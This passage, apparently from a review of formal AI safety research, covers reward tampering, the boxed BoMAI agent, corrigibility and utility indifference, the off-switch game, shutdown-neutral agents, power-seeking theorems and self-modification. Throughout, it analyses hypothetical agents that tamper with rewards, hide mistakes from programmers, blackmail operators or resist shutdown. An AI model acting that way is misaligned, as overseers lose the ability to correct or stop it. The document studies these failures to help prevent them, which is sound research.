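For the second version, Everitt and his co-authors can rule out any instrumental goal to influence the reward function under two assumptions. One is that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption fails if others can see the function, as with the bargainer who visibly rewrites its utility function to get $80 out of $100. The other is that the reward function scores only states of the world, not its own future form.

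The first version needs a further assumption to ensure that its only such goal is preserving the reward function. The function must not carry information about how the world will develop, or the agent might change it just to learn something from the user's reaction. Everitt and his co-authors say that many real situations won't fully satisfy these assumptions, but knowing them helps designers judge each case.

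They also consider agents that never treat the current reward function as final. One treats the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed but unknown goal. In the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are good, and gathers them. But it depends heavily on the designer's account of how corrections relate to what the user wants, and it might press people too hard for information. Another agent uses the counterfactual approach. It works out which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and then pursues that function.

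None of these remedies helps designers decide which reward function to choose. For example, a boat-racing agent that judged its plans by its current reward function would still go round in circles.

### Does the method still need the limit argument?

The work on reward tampering replaced Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, which relied on agents converging on the Bayesian ideal. The newer work assumes less about the agent and doesn't require it to revise its beliefs in any particular way. Its main assumptions are about the reward function and the setting, such as time passing in discrete steps and the agent acting through well-defined channels. But it still analyses optimal policies, and the 2019 version says that incentives indicate how agents behave "in the limit of increasing capability".

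Predicting that an ordinary agent will step on the switches requires something like the limit argument, because a poor learner might never discover that the switches do anything. The agent must be capable enough to find this strategy, but it needn't be perfectly rational.

Ruling out an incentive requires assuming much less, because the proof of the path rule works for every policy, not just optimal ones. If no path leads from an agent's actions through its reward function to its objective, the agent can't do better by tampering with the reward function, however capable it is. The perfectly rational agent is the worst case, since it would find any gain from tampering. The result therefore applies to real machines even if they are far from perfectly rational.

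This is a better foundation than a forecast about future machines, but it has gaps. An agent could step on a switch by accident if it makes mistakes, or on purpose if its training gave it a different objective from the one in the diagram.

The agent's beliefs also have to match the diagram. Everitt and Hutter mostly use one diagram for both the world and the agent's beliefs about it, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually learn most of what matters. This argument also relies on the limit of increasing intelligence, but it concerns the agent's beliefs. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agents are counterexamples, because they are perfectly rational but never learn that the threat they believe in isn't real.

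### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) deals directly with the problem of beliefs. It describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode.

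Power over the outside world would be useless to such an agent. It can affect that world only through the operator, who can't leave until all the rewards for the episode are settled, so no path in the diagram leads from its actions through the outside world to those rewards. Omohundro expects most intelligent agents to seek resources and power, and Cohen and colleagues present BoMAI as an exception.

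But the agent has to learn how the world works, and it may learn something false. The computer stores the operator's reward as a number in memory. The agent could hypothesize that its reward is whatever the operator gives, or that it is whatever number the memory holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. An agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting some process outside that would later change the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a diagram with good properties does not by itself guarantee that the agent will behave well.

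Their solution is to bias the agent towards hypotheses in which the outside world stays fixed during an episode. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts observations and rewards. It can use unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed number of memory cells, $\ell$, during one. The program's starting probability is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1/2$, a program that needs 20 more cells than an otherwise equal one starts out about a million times less probable. If the two always make the same predictions, evidence will never change that ratio.

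They call a hypothesis *benign* if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode could have caused. Their safety theorem says that as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards the agent always plans with a benign hypothesis. The proof first shows that after enough episodes, the agent's favoured hypothesis predicts accurately. It then shows that if $\beta$ is small enough, this hypothesis almost certainly ends up needing no more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the world. They assume that every hypothesis that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than that, so the favoured hypothesis must be benign.

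The argument depends mostly on that last assumption, which is based on the idea that keeping track of a room and the outside world takes more memory than keeping track of the room alone. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues found that among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This makes the assumption somewhat plausible, but the tasks are very different from modelling how a person might act on an AI system's advice.

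The proof also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. The agent therefore has to consider an enormous range of programs, including one that simulates the whole world, so no real computer could run the agent. The proof further assumes that the room is sealed and that nobody has tampered with the computer.

A human mentor sometimes takes over from the agent for a whole episode, more often when the agent expects to learn a lot by watching. The chance of this falls to zero over time, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor would. To get this guarantee, which AIXI lacks, BoMAI departs from perfect rationality. It plans with its most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them, and it lets the mentor explore even when it would expect more reward from acting alone.

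Both theorems describe one agent as it gains experience, so they don't depend on whether successive generations of AI systems approach an ideal. But they guarantee nothing about the agent's early episodes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent should learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there.

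An agent with no interest in outside power could still mislead or threaten the operator in the room. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can discover the errors later and try again. They take blackmail more seriously, since the agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that the operator can defeat such a threat by avoiding any action outside that the agent might have planned for. This works against an open threat, but an operator who doesn't know that an answer is harmful won't know to ignore it.

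### Where the machine's design comes back in

The method still requires some knowledge of a machine's design. In the rocks and diamonds example, two agents have the same starting reward function, observations and possible actions, but only the one that takes future changes to its reward function into account avoids correction.

The kind of agent engineers get may depend on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates what an action is worth if the best available actions follow it. A similar method called SARSA estimates what the action is worth given what the agent will actually do next. According to the later version of the paper, other analyses suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce agents that ignore such changes, and that some variants of SARSA may produce agents that take them into account.

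The way a machine represents what it knows can matter too. Suppose an agent is rewarded for the number of diamonds its camera shows in a goal area. It could tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. One remedy, proposed by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard in 2012, is to base the reward on where the agent believes the diamonds are. An agent that knows the pictures are fake would not expect them to add diamonds to the goal area, so it would have no reason to use them. But the program that computes the reward must then read the agent's beliefs correctly, so someone has to find out how the machine stores them.

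The path rule covers a single decision. In an essay on causal models of incentives, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain that people can extend it to more decisions by treating all but one as fixed. They add that this can give the wrong answer when the others adapt, as they do in systems whose parts learn from one another.

Their example is a common design called *actor-critic*, in which one part of a system, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor's objective is a high score, and the critic's is to predict the real reward accurately. The score depends on the action but not on its later effects on the world, so no path leads from the actor's decision through the state of the world to the actor's objective. By the single-decision rule, the actor has no incentive to influence the world. But the critic has learned to give high scores to actions that lead to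 rewarding states, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to bring those states about.

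## Would a perfectly rational machine keep its goals and let itself be switched off?

In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument that systems will protect their goals, and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent values the future. They used the limit argument to justify studying perfectly rational agents. The paper on causal influence diagrams used nearly the same wording three years later.

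One of their examples is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a program. After each move, the program sends back a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's utility function is this reward. The program has a bug. If the agent types a certain command, its utility function changes to one that equals 1 whatever happens on the board. Whether it types the command depends on which kind of agent it is:

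- A *hedonistic* agent values each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but overlooks self-modification, so it expects to go on following its present policy whatever it types.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but foresees that the change would alter how it plays.

Write $u_t$ for the agent's utility function at step $t$, $h_k$ for the history up to step $k$, and $\gamma$ for the discount on later steps. The hedonistic agent maximises the sum on the left, and the other two maximise the sum on the right:

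$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big].$$

The ignorant agent averages over the future that its present policy would produce, and the realistic agent over the future that its changed policy will produce. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per move on average while it tries to win, would earn nothing if it stopped trying, and counts each move 10% less than the one before. From the next move on, its options are then worth:

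| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that replacing the utility function is always optimal for the hedonistic agent, because this yields the highest possible utility at every step. They also prove that the ignorant agent gives the same value to any two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent, since it predicts the same future for both. It might therefore damage itself by accident.

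According to the theorem about the realistic agent, if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so adopting a policy that would act worse after any of them would lower its expected utility. An optimal agent will not do that, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

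All three agents optimise perfectly by their own standards, so knowing that a machine is a perfect optimiser does not tell us whether it will keep its goal. Omohundro's conclusion holds for the realistic agent, but the theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself would do, and it covers only changes to the agent. A realistic chess player would not set its utility to 1, but it might tamper with the chess program to make it report wins.

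If the original goal is the right one, the theorem means designers don't need to forbid self-modification. If the goal is wrong, the agent has the same reason to keep it and will resist correction, like the rock-gathering agent that avoided the user. Everitt and colleagues mention two less obvious cases. An agent that is supposed to learn its goal gradually may modify itself to stop learning, because it judges the future by its current goal. An agent designed to explore more than it thinks worthwhile may remove the extra exploration.

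### Putting a shutdown button into the goal

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. It should let them alter it or switch it off, and not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair any safety measure that breaks, or at least tell them about it. It should stay correctable as it changes, and any agents it builds should be correctable too.

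Penalising deception would not be enough. An agent with the wrong goal would still gain by convincing its programmers that the goal was right, so it would have a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the definition of deception didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare penalising deception to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather find a design that gives the agent no reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers.

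They study a small version of the problem. The agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It has a normal utility function that applies if nobody presses the button, and another that rewards shutting down if somebody does. The agent should shut down if someone presses the button, but it should neither prevent nor cause the press. Any machines it builds should obey the button as well. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal.

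The difficulty is choosing how much shutting down should be worth to the agent. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent could hide a mistake from them, which would reduce the value of normal operation to 9 but cut the chance to 10%. If shutting down is worth $c$, being open is worth $5 + 0.5c$ and hiding the mistake is worth $8.1 + 0.1c$, so the agent hides it if $c$ is below 7.75. The agent could also alarm the programmers, which would again reduce the value of normal operation to 9 but raise the chance to 90%. Alarming them is worth $0.9 + 0.9c$, which is more than being open if $c$ is above 10.25.

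With $c$ between those values, the agent leaves the button alone. But if each trick lowered the agent's utility by only 0.01, the safe range would shrink to between about 9.98 and 10.00. What the agent expects from normal operation can also change suddenly, for example if it wins a lottery, and the chosen payoff may then no longer be in the safe range.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested a way round this. Armstrong imagines a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. A very intelligent AI might try to gain control of the detonator or the person. But if it did not care whether the explosives went off, it would have no reason to. Soares and colleagues achieve this in their model by adding a correction to the shutdown payoff. If $U_N$ is the normal utility function and $U_S$ the one for shutdown, the correction after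 a first action $a$ is

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\,a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\,a].$$

After any first action, the agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when someone presses the button, because the correction doesn't depend on its final action.

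However, until this agent learns whether someone has pressed the button, it acts exactly as if it were certain that nobody would. If it writes software for heavy construction machinery, it will not spend any time making the machinery respond to the button. If someone does press the button, the correction compensates the agent for any loss this causes.

The agent also has a reason to press its own button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to it if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button then stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead plan to do something destructive after any bad luck, so that people would press it.

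Soares and colleagues think that a different way of calculating the correction might solve the coin problem. They are less hopeful about solving the construction machinery problem, because compensating the agent for what it loses at shutdown is central to how indifference works. They add that it isn't clear what shutting down should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building. They leave the problem open and suggest that solving it may require abandoning utility maximisation.

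Some later work looks for conditions sufficient for safety. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) shows that an AI system is guaranteed not to harm its overseer if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to give a machine a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value the human knows. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by announcing its plan and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

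Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −8. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 8 = 2.8$. A human who never makes mistakes would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The robot gains 3.2 by leaving the switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether its action is good or bad. Deferring helps because the human's decision shows whether the action is good. If lightning were as likely to hit the off switch as the human was to press it, the robot would have reason to protect the switch, because lightning doesn't strike more often when a plan is bad.

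People do make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $q$, deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-q)\times 10 - 0.4q\times 8 = 6 - 9.2q.$$

This is better than acting at once only if $q$ is below about 0.35. A robot that was certain the action was worth +10 would not accept any risk of error, since it could only lose by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that we sometimes want this, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

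The robot has less reason to defer when it is more confident that the action is good. If the chance that the action is good rises from 60% to 95%, acting at once is worth 9.1 and deferring is worth $9.5 - 9.9q$, so the robot will defer only if the human errs less than about 4% of the time. This counts against the expectation that machines will become safer as they approach perfect rationality. A more capable robot would usually be surer of its own judgement, and people would make more mistakes compared with it, so the incentive to defer could be strong in early systems and then disappear.

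If the robot's confidence is justified, people lose little from this, because it will overrule them only when doing so leaves them better off on average. The danger is a robot that is confident but wrong. Soares and colleagues had already described a case in which programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction but leave it unsure what satisfies them. The agent tries to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. It resists anyone who wants to stop it drugging people, because it is unsure only about what satisfies them, not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

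Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that knew nothing about what people wanted would not know which plans to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the loss from excessive uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They also note that in their game the robot can learn about the human's wishes only by deferring. If it could learn about them another way, it might disable the switch, learn what the human wanted, and then decide for itself.

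The game also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and reports that private information affects shutdown incentives in unintuitive ways, even under otherwise ideal conditions. For example, a robot might have test results showing that a software update is safe. If the human hasn't seen them and would sensibly cancel the update, the robot has a reason to install it without asking.

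### Careless and overcautious overseers

The original analysis of human error assumed a particular bell-shaped curve for the robot's beliefs and a particular formula for people's mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that neither is necessary, because the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers. These are the probability $p$ that the action is good, its average value $g$ if it is good, its average loss $b$ if it is bad, and the probabilities $r_g$ and $r_b$ that the human decides correctly in each case. Their result implies that deferring beats acting at once when

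$$(1-p)\,r_b\,b > p\,(1-r_g)\,g.$$

The left side is the expected loss that the human prevents, and the right side is the expected gain that the human blocks by mistake.

Whether the robot asks the overseer therefore depends on which kind of mistake the overseer makes. In the example with +10 and −8, the robot would still benefit from asking an overseer who allowed every good action but missed most of the bad ones. It would bypass an overseer who stopped every bad action but also blocked more than about 53% of the good ones. Designers may most want an overcautious overseer for a dangerous machine, but this kind of robot has more reason to ignore such an overseer than a careless one.

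Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that Wängberg and colleagues treat an irrational person as someone who deliberately picks the worse option. They also want the robot to learn what the human prefers, as a real system would. In their version, the human first sends a message comparing pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these comparisons to estimate the human's utility function and then considers a new recipe. The human sometimes chooses wrongly between two options, mostly when they are about equally good. The results are:

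| | Robot is certain of the human's utilities | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | Deferring is as good as anything else | Deferring is always best |
| Human sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | Deferring is sometimes best |

So with a fallible human, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain, and even then it might not. If communicating lowers the robot's utility even slightly, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer to a perfect human either, because it already knows what the answer would be.

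Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 comparisons, some of them mistaken. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utilities never deferred. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes deferred, even when they calculated it only roughly. The researchers conclude that engineers should not build AI systems that don't measure their own uncertainty. But their model counts any failure to defer as disabling the switch, while a real machine might act without asking and still let someone stop it.

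### Agents that do not compare long runs with short ones

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) considers the possibility that these approaches fail and the machine ends up with a bad goal and little interest in what people want. Thornley proposes to keep such a machine from resisting shutdown by leaving gaps in its preferences.

An agent with complete preferences is very unlikely to be indifferent about when it shuts down. Even if it valued a short run and a long run exactly equally, a slight improvement to the long run would give it a reason to resist shutdown. An agent with a preferential gap between the two would still have no preference after that improvement.

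Thornley therefore wants agents to satisfy a condition called POST, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is everything that happens to the agent up to its shutdown. Under POST, the agent can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but never to one of a different length. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it sometimes chooses each.

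This seems to imply that the agent would resist shutdown at random. Thornley replies that a competent agent never chooses directly between different lengths of time to run before shutdown. Whether it resists or obeys, there is some chance that it will shut down early and some chance that it will keep running, so it is always choosing between gambles that cover the same lengths with different probabilities.

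Thornley adds a principle for choosing between such gambles and illustrates it with an ice cream shop. If a wheel picks your flavour and you have no preference between any of the flavours on it, you would not pay the shopkeeper a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lengths should not give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley calls this *neutrality* and proves that it follows from the ice cream principle and a version of POST for gambles.

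Thornley tests the idea on an agent that wants only paperclips. People want to shut it down. Resisting would cost it one paperclip but would probably let it run for a second step:

| Choice | Runs for one step | Runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

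An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if it runs for one step, and 3 instead of 2 if it runs for two, so it allows shutdown even though its goal is terrible.

It does require that resisting has some downside for the agent. If resisting produced more paperclips at every length, a neutral agent would resist. Thornley also aims only at shutdown, not at other parts of corrigibility such as repairing safety measures and making sure that new agents are correctable.

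Thornley thinks engineers could train this condition into a system more easily than good values. To train an agent not to resist shutdown, they would have to teach it that avoiding shutdown by manipulating its user counts as resisting, while avoiding it by doing a good job does not. Training an agent to satisfy POST doesn't require teaching it this distinction. The proposed method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and doesn't let it remember which lengths it chose before. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues used this method to train simple agents in small grid worlds. The agents learned to pursue their goals well at each length while choosing randomly between lengths. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extend the work to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

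### What neutrality costs

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the benefit is worth the loss in performance. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) considers a grid world in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. If the best short game yields 1 coin and the best long game yields 100, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100. An agent that chooses each length half the time collects 50.5 on average, yet it gets the maximum score for usefulness, because the measure compares it only with the best result possible at each length. Thorstad points out that there is no limit to how large the loss can be. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

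Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they would rather have kept the money. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had anticipated a similar objection. The tax evader makes a mistake because they would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. That answers the charge of irrationality, but the person who wanted 100 coins is still worse off.

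The agent would behave roughly like someone certain that nothing they did could affect their chance of dying at any moment. That person might buy a smoke alarm to protect the furniture, but not to stay alive. A neutral machine might similarly take poor care of itself when its owner wants it to keep working.

Thorstad also questions whether the machine would need such treatment. Thornley had earlier proved that under six conditions, an agent that expects to do better by running than by shutting down will try to stop people pressing its shutdown button. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes the situation, because it is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous and because an agent might also care about respecting it. Thorstad's dog, for example,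 would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when asked.

This reply works for a machine that cares to some extent about people's wishes, like the robot in the off-switch game. It doesn't help with the paperclip machine, which doesn't treat a disaster for humans as a reason to stop. Thornley's proposal is a backup for when training has gone that badly wrong, so the disagreement is largely about how likely that failure is and how much performance people should give up to protect against it.

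The gaps in an agent's preferences might not last. If capable systems had to complete their preferences, Thornley's remedy would disappear as they approached the ideal. Agents with gaps can avoid exploitation by making a plan and sticking to it, as discussed earlier, so the threat of exploitation need not close the gaps. But an agent that passes up easy chances of a much longer and more productive run will often lose to one that takes them. Customers and competitors could therefore press developers to remove neutrality even if the agent had no reason to remove it from itself.

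### How many goals favour staying on?

A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about how widely this reasoning applies. They consider a world with a finite number of states, a reward function that gives each state a number, and an agent that knows how the world works and follows an optimal policy. They measure the agent's *power* in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

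Suppose the agent must choose between two options, and the futures available after one include a copy of everything available after the other, plus more. The theorem is that for most reward functions, the optimal choice is the one that keeps more futures available. "Most" here means that, for any reward function, if you consider all the versions of it made by shuffling its numbers among the states, at least as many versions favour the larger set of futures as favour the smaller one.

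A small example shows where this comes from. An agent can shut down, or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms and stay forever in whichever it likes. It doesn't discount later rewards, so only its final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to shutdown and the three rooms. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so entering the corridor is optimal in the other 18. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with that of any of the three rooms gives a reward function for which that room is best. With 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in one case out of 100.

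The theorem requires optimal policies and enough symmetry for these swaps to work. It also matters what the rewards depend on. If they depended only on the agent's first move, shutting down and entering the corridor would each have a single reward, and each would be best in half of the cases. The debate about coherence had the same problem, since its conclusion depended on which utility functions people counted. Discounting can matter too, because an impatient agent might prefer to shut down at once if the corridor were long and unpleasant.

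The main philosophical objection is that we can't learn which reward function a machine will have by counting the possible ones. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls this problem "motivational inertness". For example, if we took a parent who is about to put the children to bed and randomly shuffled how much the parent valued each possible outcome that evening, most of the resulting parents would do something else. This doesn't make it unlikely that the children will go to bed, because the parent's actual values didn't come from random shuffling.

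The same paper raises two other objections. First, Turner and colleagues' argument is about avoiding shutdown, while the worry about catastrophe depends on the claim that machines would pursue their goals with catastrophic results. Second, feasible technical changes could remove the threat. For example, the three-room agent would stop avoiding shutdown if its designers gave it the indifference correction, although this correction has its own flaws.

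Thorstad makes a related point about the informal argument that nearly any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. A machine may have several goals, and some may conflict with staying on. If it cares even moderately about human welfare, staying on could be the worse choice when that would cause a catastrophe. Concluding that it would resist shutdown in such cases requires further assumptions about what its goals are and how much weight each has.

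These objections greatly weaken the theorem as a forecast, but it still shows that designers should not expect an optimal agent to accept shutdown unless something in its goals or design favours this. Engineers don't choose goals by shuffling, but they usually reward machines for finishing tasks, and a machine that is off can't finish anything. For these machines, the coffee argument gives a better reason to expect resistance than the count of reward functions does, because it relies on what people ask machines to do. It also doesn't require a perfectly optimal policy, only a machine that can recognise that shutdown would interrupt its task and can act to prevent it.

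## Does an almost rational machine behave like a perfectly rational one?

No real machine will be perfectly rational, so a theorem about perfectly rational agents is useful to engineers only if almost rational machines behave in almost the same way. The third step of the limit argument is that they do. The coin game gives one reason for doubt, because a player who always guesses two heads can win nearly as much as a perfect player without ever making the same guess. That difference costs the player very little money. It would be more worrying if a tiny departure from perfect rationality could eventually lead to large losses.

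*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) starts from the theorem that self-modification does no harm to a perfectly rational agent that judges changes by its present goal and foresees their effects. It shows that an agent close to perfect rationality can still lose more than a negligible amount by modifying itself, depending on how it is imperfect.

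### Four ways to fall short

The agent in their model does two things at each step. It acts on the world, and it chooses the policy that it will follow at the next step. It earns a utility between 0 and 1 per step and discounts later steps by a factor $\gamma$, so the most it can expect from any point onwards is $1/(1-\gamma)$. Tětek and colleagues consider four imperfections and put an upper limit on the value that each can cost, measured from step $t$ onwards:

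| Imperfection | Size of the error | Upper limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong utility function | Off by up to $\epsilon$ at each step | $\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$ |
| Wrong beliefs | Probabilities of the next observation off by up to $\epsilon$ | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$ |
| Wrong discounting | Uses $\gamma$ when a larger $\gamma^*$ is correct | about $\frac{2(\gamma^*)^{h}-1}{1-\gamma^*}$ |
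| Suboptimal choices | First choice up to $\epsilon$ worse than the best | $\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ |

In the third row, $h$ is the number of steps after which the agent counts utility half as much.

Only the last limit depends on $t$. An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge will not turn itself into something it expects to do worse, so its losses do not build up as it modifies itself.

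A constant loss can still be large. Suppose a machine yields a utility of 1 per step until it breaks, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. An agent can run it in a way that never breaks it, or in a way that has a 2% chance of breaking it at each step. The agent thinks the chance is 1% either way. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, but the agent sees no difference between the two and may choose the risky one, which is worth about 33 instead of 100. Impatience can cause an even larger loss. An agent that discounts by 10% per step prefers full utility for seven steps and nothing afterwards to nothing for seven steps and full utility forever after, because it values these at 5.2 and 4.8. If the correct discount is 1%, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2.

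Suboptimal choices are different because the loss can grow exponentially. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, so an agent can expect at most 10, and its first choice is at most 0.1 worse than the best. The limit on its loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 0.8 at step 21 and 6.8 at step 41. By step 45 the agent may be losing all 10.

This happens because of discounting. Losing all 10 from step 45 onwards reduces the plan's value at step 1 by only $10 \times 0.9^{44}$, or about 0.097. A plan that ends in complete failure therefore counts as almost optimal. To show that the limit is nearly exact, Tětek and colleagues describe a chain of policies in which each one acts well and picks the next, until one acts as badly as possible from then on. Heavier discounting makes the failure come sooner. With a 1% discount and a first error of the same relative size, total loss would take about 460 steps.

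They compare this agent with one that cannot modify itself and makes a new, almost optimal choice at every step. That agent never falls more than 0.1 short. The self-modifying agent can do worse because it has to be accurate only at the start, and can then hand over to a successor that isn't. If every successor were also almost optimal when it took over, the loss would stay small. So it isn't enough for engineers to check only the first version of such a machine.

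Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that its utility function neither rewards nor penalises such changes, and that nobody corrects it. Someone who cared only about the discounted total from step 1 would also lose little. But engineers may discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and the people who rely on the machine at step 45 will care what it does then.

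### Smaller errors or more steps

The formula for suboptimal choices gives two different answers about the limit. Write $L(\epsilon,t)$ for the largest possible loss. For a fixed number of steps, the loss disappears as the error shrinks, and with no error at all we get the original theorem back. For a fixed error, however small, the loss rises to the maximum as the steps go on:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\,\lim_{\epsilon\to 0} L(\epsilon,t) = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\,\lim_{t\to\infty} L(\epsilon,t) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

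The same thing happens without any discounting. To illustrate with our own invented numbers, suppose a machine has a 1% chance at each step of making a lasting harmful change to itself. The chance that it has made none is about 37% after 100 steps and 0.7% after 500. If engineers cut the risk to 0.01% per step, the chance after 500 steps rises to 95%, but after 50,000 steps it is back to 0.7%.

"The limit of increasing intelligence" doesn't specify which of these limits to take first. If machines become more accurate but do the same amount of work, they approach the ideal. But if they also run for longer or modify themselves more often, their error per step must shrink faster than the number of steps grows, and the limit argument doesn't show that it will.

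Correction changes the outcome too. Suppose people have a 10% chance at each step of noticing and repairing a harmful change. The machine with the 1% risk will then be free of harmful changes about 91% of the time, however long it runs. Tětek and colleagues leave correction out of their model and regard their result as a further argument for research on corrigibility.

A harmful change can look like an improvement when the agent makes it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a result by Wang and colleagues that changes which improve a system's performance now can destroy the conditions it needs for learning later. For example, a system might keep increasing the complexity of the patterns it can fit until it fits every past correction perfectly but learns nothing from them that applies to new cases. The usual guarantees about learning hold only if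 there is a fixed limit on the complexity of everything the system could turn itself into.

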